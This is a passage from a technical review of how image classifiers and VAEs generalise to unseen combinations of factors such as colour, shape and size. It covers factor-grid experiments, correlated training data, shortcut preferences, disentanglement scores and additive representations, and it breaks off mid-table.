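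| I-RAVEN | 3 | 0 | 11.3 | 17.5 | | | |
| dSprites | 4 | 0 | 21.4 | 86.7 | 97.9 | | |
| CLEVR | 4 | 0 | 24.7 | 45.5 | 71.7 | | |
| Shapes3D | 5 | 0 | 85.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | |
| MPI3D | 6 | 0 | 41.6 | 55.6 | 95.0 | 65.5 | 96.0 |

On familiar combinations, the same networks scored above 98% on every dataset except Cars3D, where they scored above 90%.

The steep rise on dSprites between *c* = 1 and *c* = 2 suggests that the network had merged pairs of labels. It could handle a new set of three labels if it had seen each pair, but it usually failed on a new pair. On I-RAVEN and CLEVR, it also failed on many new combinations whose pairs had all appeared in training, so merged pairs cannot fully explain the failures.

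Shapes3D remained the easiest dataset at *c* = 1, even though it and MPI3D both now had left-out pairs. This supports the fixed-position explanation. MPI3D's extra label makes exact match stricter, but not enough to explain the difference in scores. If errors on different labels were independent, the scores would imply about 97% accuracy per label on Shapes3D and 86% on MPI3D.

The drop on MPI3D at *c* = 4 probably occurs because the excluded ranges widen as *c* increases. For each joint of the robot arm, the excluded range covers 18 of the 40 positions at *c* = 3 and 30 at *c* = 4. Other kinds of network show the same drop.

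At *c* = 0, where every test image contains at least one value missing from training, no network exceeded 0.01% accuracy on any dataset. For most of these networks, this follows almost directly from the task, because they choose between fixed classes and training lowers the score of any class that never occurs. They then have practically no chance of choosing that class in testing. The regression tests of Schott and colleagues are more informative about extrapolation, because a network that outputs a number can come close to the correct value.

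Some pairs of labels were much harder than others. When Camposampiero and colleagues left out one pair at a time, shape and size was hard for almost every architecture on every dataset that has both. On dSprites, most networks got exactly 0% of the left-out combinations right, although they got all the familiar ones right. Random guessing would do better, so the networks must have systematically given every new combination at least one wrong label. This extends the results of Montero and colleagues, who found that autoencoders had difficulty with factors that affect the same pixels.

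More training did not help either. The researchers trained a ResNet-101 for up to 240 times as many steps, because some networks learn a general solution long after they have memorised their training data, known as *grokking*. The network showed no such late improvement on selected pairs of labels from Cars3D, dSprites and I-RAVEN, and some runs got worse even on familiar combinations.

### Two different results for MPI3D

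The two studies broadly agree on dSprites and Shapes3D, but Camposampiero and colleagues report much better results on the photographs of MPI3D. Their ResNet-101 got all six labels right on 89% of test images at *c* = 5 and on 42% at *c* = 1. In the earlier study, a ResNet-101 trained from scratch had an R² of only 0.26 for composition. Camposampiero and colleagues could not identify the cause of the difference, because the studies used different networks, image preparation and tasks (choosing classes or predicting numbers).

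The size of the gap in the training data is another likely cause. Both studies leave out images in which the two arm joints are in high positions at the same time:

| Study | Left-out positions of each joint | Share of joint-position pairs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Schott and colleagues, composition | 34 of 40 | 72% |
| Camposampiero and colleagues, *c* = 1 | 6 of 40 | 2% |

The earlier study's training data left out most of the positions the arm can reach, and the network had to predict both joint angles there. The later study included almost all of the arm's positions in training, so the difficulty came mostly from other pairs of factors, such as object colour and shape. Its higher scores therefore don't show that newer networks have solved the earlier test.

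### Pretrained networks

Networks trained on large photograph collections often need less data for a new task, so one might expect them to handle new combinations better. Camposampiero and colleagues found the opposite. They took networks trained on about a thousand categories of ImageNet photographs, trained them further on the factor datasets, and compared them with the same architectures trained from scratch. These are the percentages of fully correct images at *c* = 1:

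| Network | Shapes3D, from scratch | Shapes3D, pretrained | MPI3D, from scratch | MPI3D, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 79.9 | 62.3 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.1 | 67.6 | 42.5 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 74.5 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 24.6 |

On these two datasets, the pretrained networks were almost as accurate as the others on familiar combinations, so the loss is specific to new ones. On Cars3D, pretraining also lowered accuracy on familiar combinations (from 93% to 67% for ResNet-101), which suggests a general problem with the further training.

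Schott and colleagues had more mixed results with pretraining. It raised ResNet-50's extrapolation score on MPI3D from 0.22 to 0.54, but lowered it on Shapes3D from 0.63 to 0.46. Both groups updated all of the network's weights during further training, which may overwrite useful features learned from the photographs. When Schott and colleagues trained only the last layer, however, the results were consistently worse.

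### A separate network for each label

The best and most direct design in the comparison by Camposampiero and colleagues used a separate ResNet-18 for each label, so that one network learned only shape, another only object colour, and so on. At *c* = 1, this raised accuracy from 85% to 96% on Shapes3D, from 42% to 71% on MPI3D and from 21% to 61% on dSprites.

A plausible reason is that a single network that classifies both shape and colour must encode them in the same representation, so a feature such as "purple cube" helps predict both labels. Such a feature is less useful to a network that classifies only shape, because the correct label is the same for cubes of every colour.

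The separate networks also had a different final layer, which compares the representation with a fixed vector for each possible value. Neighbouring values have similar vectors. This layer made little difference on most datasets but helped considerably on dSprites, so separating the networks accounts for only part of the improvement there.

Size alone does not explain the advantage of separate networks, since ResNet-152, a much larger single network than ResNet-18, reached only 46% on MPI3D. But each label needs its own complete network, so six labels require six times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as one.

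### Attribute Invariant Networks

To reduce this cost, Camposampiero and colleagues separated only the beginning and the end of the network. In an *Attribute Invariant Network* (AIN), the prediction for label *i* is

*f*ᵢ(*x*) = *g*ᵢ(*m*(*h*ᵢ(*x*)))

Each label *i* has its own encoder *h*ᵢ and final classifier *g*ᵢ, while all labels share the large middle part *m*. In the experiments, each *h*ᵢ was just the first convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, and *m* was most of the rest.

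The separation takes effect in training. A network learns by calculating the *gradient* of its error, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter to reduce the error. If *L*ⱼ is the error on label *j*, it depends only on *h*ⱼ, *m* and *g*ⱼ, so for any other label *i*

∂*L*ⱼ / ∂*h*ᵢ = 0

If the network gets an object's colour wrong, the correction changes the colour encoder and the shared part but not the shape encoder. In an ordinary network, correcting the same error would change the first layer, which all labels share.

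The table compares the three designs at *c* = 1, again as percentages of fully correct images:

| Dataset | One ResNet-18 | AIN | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

On these four datasets, AINs achieved nearly four fifths of the improvement that separate networks gave, with 6.4 to 16% more parameters than a single ResNet-18. The average gain over all six datasets was 23.4 percentage points. AINs add so few parameters that the gain must come mainly from how the network is divided. But they save less computation than memory, because the shared part processes each encoder's output separately.

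The name "attribute invariant" overstates what the design guarantees. The equation ensures that errors on colour do not alter the shape encoder, but the prediction for shape may still change when only the colour changes. The shape encoder receives the whole image, including its colours, and the shared middle part learns from every label. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither AINs nor fully separate networks guarantee independence between labels.

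They also tested the designs on MPI3D with imperfect labels. They removed the labels for object colour and one arm joint, and replaced two labels with random values in 10% of the training images. At *c* = 1, a single ResNet-50 scored 38%, the AIN 47% and the separate networks 71%. The AIN matched the separate networks at *c* = 2 (68%) and *c* = 3 (84%).

### Iterated learning

Another remedy is to change the training procedure instead of dividing the network. *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (Ren, Galkin and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea from research on how languages evolve. According to one theory, languages became systematic because each generation of children had to learn them from limited examples, and regular patterns are easier to pass on than exceptions.

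Very few of the codes that could distinguish every combination of factor values are compositional, meaning that each factor has its own position and each of its values always has the same symbol there. With *m* factors of *v* values each, there are *v*ᵐ combinations and (*v*ᵐ)! ways to assign *v*ᵐ distinct codewords to them, but only *m*! × (*v*!)ᵐ of these assignments are compositional. For floor and wall colour in Shapes3D, where *m* = 2 and *v* = 10, that is about 2.6 × 10¹³ out of 10¹⁵⁸. A compositional code is also much shorter to describe, because it needs 20 entries, one for each floor colour and each wall colour, while an arbitrary code needs 100, one for each combination.

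Ren and colleagues tried to favour such short descriptions by training a network in generations:

1. A new student encoder learns to reproduce the representations of the previous generation's encoder, the teacher.
2. The student receives a new final layer, and the two train together on the real task.
3. The student becomes the teacher of the next generation.

The first step favours codes that a fresh network can learn easily, and the second keeps the information that the task requires.

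They combined this with *simplicial embeddings*, which make the representation more like a string of symbols. This method divides the encoder's output into groups and applies the softmax function, which turns each group into positive numbers that add up to 1. With a suitable setting, one number in each group is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, so each group roughly represents one symbol from a list. The student then learns to predict the teacher's symbols.

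One experiment trained a ResNet-18 to predict a weighted sum of four Shapes3D factors (floor, wall and object hue, and object size), then tested it on combinations missing from training. Neither iterated learning nor simplicial embeddings alone improved on ordinary training, but using both clearly reduced the error on new combinations. The combined method did slightly worse on the training images, as one would expect if it relied less on memorising them.

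Ren and colleagues also measured whether images with similar factor values had similar representations. With simplicial embeddings alone, this similarity stopped rising after about 200 passes through the training data and then slowly fell, but it kept rising when using both methods together. A network that first learned to output the true factor values did better still.

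## What a network learns when factors are correlated

The training sets in the previous section either included a combination of factor values or left it out. In most real data, some combinations are common and others are rare. Bananas are usually yellow, for example, and cows usually stand on grass. A researcher can reproduce this by sampling some combinations from a factor grid more often than others. The factors in the training set are then *correlated*, meaning that the value of one helps predict the value of another. Because the full grid is still available, the researcher can test the network on images in which the correlation is absent or reversed.

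### Drawing the grid unevenly

Suppose half of the images in a dataset show a cube and half show a sphere, and each object is red or blue. Let *q* be the probability that an object has the colour paired with its shape, red for cubes and blue for spheres.

| *q* | Red cubes | Blue cubes | Red spheres | Blue spheres | Shapes named correctly from colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no correlation) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
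| 0.75 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 1 (perfect correlation) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

When 95% of the red objects in the training images are cubes (*q* = 0.95), a network can use colour as a shortcut, predicting "cube" for everything red and being right 95% of the time. If the test images reverse the correlation, so that *q* = 0.05, its accuracy on red objects falls to 5%.

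For factors with ordered values, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, used a smooth version. With both factors scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of drawing the values *c*₁ and *c*₂ together is proportional to

exp(−(*c*₁ − *c*₂)² / 2σ²)

A smaller σ gives a stronger correlation. If the correlated factors in Shapes3D are object size and viewing angle, small objects appear mostly from one side and large objects mostly from the other. At σ = 0.7, a perfectly matched pair is 2.8 times as common as the smallest object seen from the angle that matches the largest. At σ = 0.4 it is 23 times as common, and at σ = 0.2 about 270,000 times, so the mismatched pair practically never appears in training.

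When two factors are perfectly correlated, as in the *k* = 1 design of Uselis and colleagues, the labels could refer to either one. If every cube in the training data is red and every sphere is blue, the network's prediction for a red sphere shows which factor it has learned to use.

### Which factor the network picks

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues built such a test from a coloured version of dSprites. They took three values each of colour, size, shape and orientation and made all four factors vary together. Class 1 might be small white squares, class 2 medium red ellipses and class 3 large green hearts, with a different orientation for each class. Training therefore covered only 3 of the 81 possible combinations of these factors, while position varied freely.

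The other combinations show which factor the network uses. If it puts a small green ellipse in class 1, it is using size. Class 2 would indicate shape, and class 3 colour. Scimeca and colleagues gave each network a score for each factor, equal to the share of images from all 81 combinations for which its answer matched that factor. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the others, because any other factor agrees with colour in a third of the combinations.

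They trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, with ten runs of each. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer used only colour. The ResNet relied on colour slightly less and also used some size, then shape, then orientation. When they removed colour from the matched factors, size became dominant.

The same test on photographs of faces gave a weaker order, with ethnicity ahead of gender and age. None of these three labels fully explained the networks' 100% accuracy on images like those in training, so the networks probably also used some feature that nobody had labelled. A factor grid avoids this problem because every factor that varies between its images is labelled.

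Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, got a compatible result with different images and a different measure. Their Trifeature dataset has ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 images of each combination at random positions and angles. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and a ResNet-50 on labels that two of the features predicted perfectly, then used linear probes to test how easily they could read each of the two from the representation. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape than texture. In some layers, the less readable feature was even harder to read than in an untrained network, although it predicted every label.

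A probe measures what a representation contains, whereas Scimeca and colleagues tested what the network's answers depend on. Both kinds of evidence rank colour above shape. The rank of texture is less certain, because Hermann and Lampinen mention earlier work in which networks trained on ImageNet photographs relied on texture more than shape, the opposite of their own result. The ranking probably depends on how the shapes and textures in a dataset are drawn.

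### Why colour wins

To explain which features a network prefers, Hermann and Lampinen tested an AlexNet with random weights and found that a linear probe could already decode colour perfectly from its last convolutional layer. The probe was less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture, the same order as the network's preference after training. On this account, training strengthens whichever useful feature is easiest to decode before training.

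Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by simplicity. The formal measure, *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length of the shortest program that does a job. Nobody can compute it in general, so they used a substitute, the number of parameters in the smallest ResNet that could learn the labels with less than 1% error on the training images:

| Factor | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| colour | 1,200 |
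| size | 4,600 |
| shape | 17,600 |
| orientation | more than 273,000 |

The argument then relies on an earlier theoretical result. When a network's parameters are chosen at random, the probability of getting a particular function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. Networks that use colour should therefore occupy far more of the parameter space than networks that use orientation, so training should be more likely to end at one of them.

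To check this, the researchers took networks that used a known factor, disturbed their parameters by varying amounts and retrained them. Networks that used colour returned to it even after large disturbances, and the others drifted towards colour. But shape was more stable than size by this measure, even though size needs fewer parameters and the ResNet was more likely to use it. The explanation therefore accounts for the two ends of the ranking better than for the middle. It also depends on the kind of network, because simplicity was estimated with a ResNet, which receives colour directly in the pixel values but has to compute an angle from many pixels.

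### Shortcuts that work most of the time

When two features are perfectly correlated, a network can predict the label equally well from either. When the easier feature is less accurate, the network could do better by using the harder one, but it may not. Hermann and Lampinen showed this with strings of 32 binary digits instead of images. A weighted sum was enough to extract the easy feature, while the hard feature required a nonlinear calculation and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The researchers varied how often the easy feature agreed with the label. At 80%, the network already relied on it more than on the more accurate hard feature.

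Their training set had only 256 examples, and the size of the training set may matter a great deal. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. A model *p* trained on *N* images has a total cost of

*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits needed to correct its prediction for each image. A colour model has a small *L* and a shape model a small *D*. Setting the two totals equal gives the size of the training set at which shape becomes the cheaper choice:

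*N* = (*L*_shape − *L*_colour) / (*D*_colour − *D*_shape)

Suppose that the shape model takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the colour model and makes no errors. At *q* = 0.75, colour leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about each label, so the network switches to shape at about 2,500 images. At *q* = 0.95, colour leaves only 0.29 bits, and the network switches at about 7,000 images. At *q* = 1, colour leaves no uncertainty, so the network never switches, however many images it is trained on.

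Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits, where a network had to tell low digits from high ones and the colour of the digit was a shortcut. They estimated *L* from how quickly a network learned each feature by itself. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch.

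In a second experiment, more data had the opposite effect. The researchers added small watermarks that the network had to memorise one by one. These predicted the label very well, but only within particular parts of the training data. The network relied on the digit when trained on a moderate number of images, but switched to the watermarks when trained on many more. Collecting more data of the same kind can therefore remove a simple shortcut and introduce a complicated one.

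### Correlated factors without labels

Unlike the networks in the experiments so far, a VAE has no label to predict, but correlated factors still affect it because its prior treats the coordinates of the representation as independent. Suppose size and viewing angle are correlated in the training images, and a VAE gives each its own coordinate. If the two coordinates vary independently, the decoder will draw large objects from angles that are rare for them as often as from the usual ones, so the model will assign probability to images that hardly ever occur. Träuble and colleagues proved that, when the factors are correlated and the prior is independent, a model can match the distribution of the training images perfectly only if its representation is entangled.

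Locatello and colleagues proved that when factors are independent, the images provide no basis for preferring a disentangled representation to an entangled one. When factors are correlated, an entangled representation scores better on the training objective.

Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 VAEs of six kinds on versions of Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D that each had one correlated pair of factors. When object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, the networks typically encoded them in two coordinates that each mixed both factors. The first followed the main trend, so that the object grew as the view turned, and the second captured the small deviations from that trend.

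The researchers measured how hard it was to separate two factors from their coordinates, with higher scores for more mixing:

| σ | Shapes3D, size and angle | Shapes3D, typical other pair | MPI3D, the two arm joints | MPI3D, typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| no correlation | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

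The effect was large on Shapes3D and small on MPI3D, where the VAEs separated the factors poorly to begin with. Only the correlated pair was affected, so the usual disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, were not enough to reveal the problem.

One entangled network still redrew rare combinations correctly. Träuble and colleagues took the least entangled of the networks trained with size and angle correlated at σ = 0.2 and tested it on large and small objects seen from angles at which they had almost never appeared in training. In the network's representation, lines of equal size and lines of equal angle formed a slanted grid, and the new images fell where an extension of that grid would put them. Montero and colleagues' autoencoders, by contrast, could not redraw the purple pills. The evidence for this success comes from inspecting one network by eye. Size and angle are also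 both ordered, which may make a pattern easier to extend than with a categorical factor such as shape.

### A few labels, or pairs of images

If the two factors are mixed in a regular way, a little information should be enough to separate them. Träuble and colleagues used a handful of images labelled with size and angle to find the two coordinates in each trained VAE that encoded these factors. They then fitted a linear regression from these coordinates to the true values and replaced the coordinates with the predictions.

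With 100 labelled images, the mixing score at σ = 0.2 fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell only to 0.15. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels reduced it from 0.26 to 0.10, almost as low as for the other pairs. The linear correction fails if the correlation has spread over more than two coordinates or if a factor has no natural order, but a small nonlinear network can help in those cases.

Pairs of images worked even better, without any labels. Ada-GVAE was trained on pairs that differed in exactly one factor, with the correlation kept intact within the pairs. If size changed, its new value came from the sizes that usually occur at that angle, so the difference was often tiny. The networks still separated the factors much better at every strength of correlation, and often perfectly.

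As with independent factors, two images that differ only in the object's size show that size and angle can vary separately, even if the difference is small. Photographs of people, for example, do not usually come in such pairs.

### Asking only that combinations be possible

Another option is to replace the assumption of independence with a weaker one. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) assume only that every combination of values is possible, even if some are very rare. A cow on sand, for example, is unusual but possible. In the table of cubes and spheres, *q* = 0.95 satisfies this condition, but *q* = 1 does not.

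A picture helps to show why the weaker condition can still separate factors. Plot all possible pairs of size and angle as points. If every combination is possible, they fill a square, however unevenly. An entangled representation that rotates the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond. The smallest upright box around a diamond has four empty corners, which stand for pairs of coordinate values that occur separately but never together. The penalty that Roth and colleagues use looks for such gaps:

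1. Encode a batch of images.
2. For two coordinates, list every combination of the values that occur in the batch.
3. For each combination, find the distance to the nearest image in the batch.
4. Take the largest of these distances as the penalty, and add up the penalties for all pairs of coordinates.

They trained networks on correlated versions of Shapes3D and calculated DCI disentanglement on uncorrelated images. All correlated pairs had σ = 0.1. In the last row, one factor was correlated with all the others at σ = 0.2.

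| Correlation in training | β-VAE | β-VAE with the new penalty |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.707 | 0.912 |
| one pair | 0.716 | 0.809 |
| two pairs | 0.556 | 0.676 |
| three pairs | 0.371 | 0.479 |
| one factor with all others | 0.380 | 0.635 |

The penalty helped in every row, but it did not eliminate the effect of correlation. At σ = 0.1, a pair of values from opposite ends is *e*⁵⁰ times rarer than a matched pair, so no training set of realistic size contains one. The corners of the square are then empty in the data too, and the assumption fails in practice even though it holds in theory. On MPI3D the best score was 0.328 without correlation and 0.143 with three correlated pairs. The researchers also tuned each method's settings for the best results, which requires known factors.

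Correlation seems to affect some newer methods less. The diffusion-based method in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* rewards parts that the model can recombine into plausible images, and does not reward independence. Its DCI score on Shapes3D was 0.84 without correlation and 0.80 with three correlated pairs of factors, over three random seeds.

Labelling the factors does not solve the problem if training still requires their representations to be independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) considers networks that learn a separate part of the representation for each labelled factor. If colour and shape are correlated, the parts that correctly encode them must share information, so penalising shared information makes the network worse at its task. The paper instead proposes *conditional* independence, so that among images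 with the same shape, the part for shape contains no information about colour.

Factors can be correlated even when their labels are independent. Suppose shape is labelled only "round" or "angular", and among the round objects, spheres are usually red and pills usually blue. Roundness may be independent of colour, but the kind of round object still predicts colour. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) treats such *hidden correlations* separately from those between labels.

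### Scoring a representation when factors depend on each other

Correlation also distorts the scores. In the example with *q* = 0.95, a representation that encodes shape and colour without error, in one coordinate each, is perfectly disentangled. But its colour coordinate still carries 0.71 bits of information about shape, because the two factors are correlated, so the mutual information gap for shape is only 1 − 0.71 = 0.29.

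Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, propose two scores that avoid this. Let *z* be a coordinate sorted into bins, *y* a factor, *I* their mutual information and *H* the entropy:

minimality = *I*(*z*; *y*) / *H*(*z*)

sufficiency = *I*(*z*; *y*) / *H*(*y*)

Minimality is 1 if the coordinate contains nothing beyond the factor, and sufficiency is 1 if the coordinate contains everything about the factor. In the example, the shape coordinate scores 1 on both, whatever the value of *q*. Almudévar and Ortega compared the scores with the behaviour of 36 encoders on each of dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D. As they made the factors more dependent, sufficiency still predicted how well a classifier could learn a factor from a single coordinate and 1,000 images, while the older scores became much less reliable. Minimality best predicted whether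 a coordinate stayed the same when other factors changed.

The new scores can also be misleading. At *q* = 1, a coordinate that follows only colour gets a perfect score for shape, because colour and shape always vary together in those images. A factor grid makes this problem simple to avoid. Roth and colleagues trained on correlated images but calculated the score on balanced ones.

### Measuring reliance by changing one factor

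Balanced test images show that a network uses a shortcut. The full grid of factor combinations also supplies exact counterfactuals, which are versions of an image with only one factor changed, even for combinations missing from training. Comparing the network's outputs before and after the change shows how much that factor affects the output for each image.

It is hard to turn thousands of such changes into one number. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) tested this on five tasks with yes-or-no answers. Three asked for object colour, wall colour or object shape. The fourth was the *exclusive or* (XOR) of colour and shape, which is "yes" if exactly one of two conditions holds, such as "the object is red" and "the object is a cube". In the fifth, the wall determined which factor decided the answer. Two kinds of network, each trained on each task with three random seeds, gave 30 models. With six factors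 per model, this made 180 model–factor pairs to assess.

The XOR task shows why a plain average fails. Making a blue object red changes the correct answer from "no" to "yes" for spheres and from "yes" to "no" for cubes. If cubes and spheres are equally common, the changes average to zero, although the network depends on colour for every image.

Averaging the sizes of the changes, without their signs, avoids the cancellation but hides reversals. Lei You demonstrated this with three further tasks in which object colour decided the answer as long as the wall had its original colour. With a different wall, colour kept its effect (*Direct*), lost it (*Gate*) or had the opposite effect (*Invert*). The table shows what an ideal network would give if half the images had the different wall and a full effect counted as 1:

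| Task | Change in the original direction | Change in the opposite direction | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Invert | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An effect's average size is the same whether the effect is stable or reverses half the time. In 30 networks trained on these tasks, this average had almost no correlation with how often the answers actually swapped (−0.04). The change in the opposite direction, which Lei You calls *contradiction*, had a correlation of 0.96 with swap frequency.

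Many explanation methods also measure a network's responses to damaged images, such as ones with parts covered or blurred. To study the effect of this damage, Lei You started from noise and gradually revealed both images of a counterfactual pair, recording the difference in output at each stage. If the outputs for the complete images clearly differ, earlier differences in the same direction count as *evidence* and those in the opposite direction as contradiction. If the final outputs are almost the same, all earlier differences count as *fragility*.

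Of the 180 model–factor pairs, 125 had no meaningful effect on complete images and 48 had a clear one. Fragility made up an average of 96.8% of the response in the first group. In one shape classifier, floor colour caused nearly as large a total response as shape, although it made no difference on complete images. When Lei You ranked factors by total response, a factor without a real effect ranked above one with a real effect in 7.3% of comparisons.

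Sorting the responses reduced this to zero, but largely by construction, because real effects and evidence are both defined using the complete images. A researcher who has a factor grid can compare the complete images directly. Sorting is most useful when a factor's effect depends on context, or when someone wants to know how a network will react to incomplete images.

A stronger test compared the evidence from counterfactuals with an outcome measured separately. Lei You trained shape classifiers on images in which wall colour agreed with the label 95% or 99% of the time, and saved 52 checkpoints during training. The outcome was each checkpoint's drop in accuracy when the agreement went from 95% to 5%. This drop is 90 percentage points for a network that uses only wall colour and zero for one that uses only shape. The evidence for wall colour minus the evidence for shape had a correlation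 of 0.94 with the drop, so the counterfactuals predicted which networks would fail when the agreement was reversed.

In six of the eight runs, the network's reliance on the wall changed during training. The other two runs, both small vision transformers trained at 99% agreement, relied on the wall throughout. At 99% agreement, knowing the wall leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about each label, so by the reasoning of Marty and colleagues, a network gains very little by also learning the shape.

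## How many combinations a network must see, and the representation it then forms

A researcher can help a network handle new combinations by collecting more images of the combinations already in the training set or by adding images of other combinations. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues compared these two approaches using their design in which each of *n* values occurs with *k* partners. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on Shapes3D, dSprites, PUG, coloured handwritten digits and FunnySprites, a new dataset of irregular shapes drawn by connecting 5 to 15 points. They repeated the main tests on MPI3D.

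### More images or more combinations

When each label has three values and each value is paired with two values of the other label, training covers six of the nine combinations. The networks were almost perfect on these six, but on the other three their reported accuracy fell by 27 to 95%. Accuracy on the handwritten digits, for example, fell by about 78%. In every dataset, accuracy on one label fell much less, by between 3% (orientation in FunnySprites) and 17% (object colour in Shapes3D).

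A drop of 95% leaves an accuracy of about 5%, whereas guessing among three values would give 33%. The design can explain this, because each colour occurs with only two of the three sizes in training. A network can therefore learn to rule out the third size for each colour, but that size is always the right answer in the test.

Uselis and colleagues tested the effect of more data by keeping the combinations fixed and increasing the number of images fourfold, from 7,500 to 30,000 on Shapes3D and the coloured digits, and up to 120,000 on dSprites and FunnySprites. Accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80% below accuracy on seen ones.

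This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because the paper gives *k* = 1 for it, meaning each value has one partner. The two labels therefore always change together, and the network will usually give the same answer for both. At most one of those answers can be right on an unseen pair, which limits average accuracy to about 50% however many images the network sees. (The description may also contain a mistake, since three cells of Shapes3D hold only 18,000 different images, not 30,000.) The MPI3D result is more informative because each value had two partners, which is enough to tell the labels apart, and more images still did not help.

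Adding partners helped a great deal. The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs for the ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer:

| Dataset | Partners per value | Training images | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| FunnySprites | 13 of 14 | 60,000 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| FunnySprites | 13 of 14 | 120,000 | not given | 57.3% |

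On the digits, doubling the number of partners while keeping the number of images the same raised the ResNet's accuracy by 29 percentage points. On FunnySprites, the transformer trained on twice as many images did worse.

More values per label also helped. In one series of tests, each value appeared in training with all but one of its possible partners (*k* = *n* − 1). The share of pairs in training therefore rose with *n*, from 67% at *n* = 3 to 90% at *n* = 10, so this series cannot separate the effect of more values from that of a larger share. In a second series, the researchers held *k* fixed, and accuracy on unseen pairs still improved as *n* rose, even though the share of pairs in training fell. A likely reason is that a network can memorise a few combinations one by one, but with many values it becomes easier to learn each label separately.

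### Three phases

Uselis and colleagues also examined the representations. They trained linear probes on images of all pairs, including those missing from the network's own training, to find out whether the representation contained both labels at all. The results fall into three phases, depending on the share of pairs seen in training (*k*/*n*):

| Share of pairs seen | Probe trained on all pairs | Network's accuracy on unseen pairs |
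|---|---|---|
| below 10% | below 80% | about chance |
| 25 to 75% | about 100% | 60 to 80% |
| above 75% | about 100% | above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the representation contains enough information to identify both labels for every pair. The network's own output layer still makes mistakes because it was trained only on the seen pairs, and the representations of unseen pairs do not lie where it would classify them correctly. In the last phase they do, and the representation has become largely additive, a property explained below.

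These phases describe different networks trained on different data, not stages that one network passes through during training. Their limits are approximate. Networks trained on FunnySprites reached only 80% with 93% of the pairs in training, and Shapes3D cannot show the first phase because with eight values, even a single partner is 12.5%.

### Additive representations

A representation is *additive* if it is a sum of one vector per factor value. For a red cube,

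*z*(red, cube) = *u*(red) + *u*(cube)

and the same vector *u*(red) appears in the sum for every other red object. Ten colours and four shapes then need only 14 vectors to produce all 40 combinations.

To measure how close a network comes to this, the researchers first estimate the vectors. Their estimate of *u*(red), for example, is the average representation of all red objects minus the average representation of all objects. They then rebuild each representation by adding these vectors and calculate R², the share of the representations' variance that the sums reproduce. R² was above 0.8 in the last of the three phases.

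An additive representation makes unseen combinations predictable. Take three colours and three shapes, with two partners per value:

| | cube (1) | cylinder (2) | sphere (3) |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| **red (1)** | ● | ● | ○ |
| **green (2)** | ○ | ● | ● |
| **blue (3)** | ● | ○ | ● |

Training contains no red sphere, but it contains a red cube, a blue cube and a blue sphere. Writing *z*₁₃ for the representation of colour 1 with shape 3,

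*z*₁₃ = *z*₁₁ − *z*₃₁ + *z*₃₃

The two cube vectors on the right-hand side cancel, as do the two blue vectors, leaving *u*(red) + *u*(sphere). The other two missing pairs follow in the same way. For example, the green cube is *z*₂₁ = *z*₂₂ − *z*₁₂ + *z*₁₁. Brady and colleagues used the same identity for decoders, where the sum was an image instead of a representation.

Uselis and colleagues state this as a proposition for two labels with *n* values each. If the representation is additive and the 2*n* vectors for the label values span 2*n* − 1 dimensions, a change of colour never has the same effect on the representation as a change of shape. Seeing each value with two values of the other label is then enough to construct a linear classifier that is correct on all *n*(*n* − 2) unseen pairs. With eight sizes and eight colours, 16 combinations would be enough to classify the other 48 correctly.

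### When two partners are not enough

The proof uses the staggered design shown in the table, and the proposition fails for some other designs with two partners per value. Suppose sizes 1 and 2 occur only with colours 1 and 2, and sizes 3 and 4 only with colours 3 and 4:

| | colour 1 | colour 2 | colour 3 | colour 4 |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
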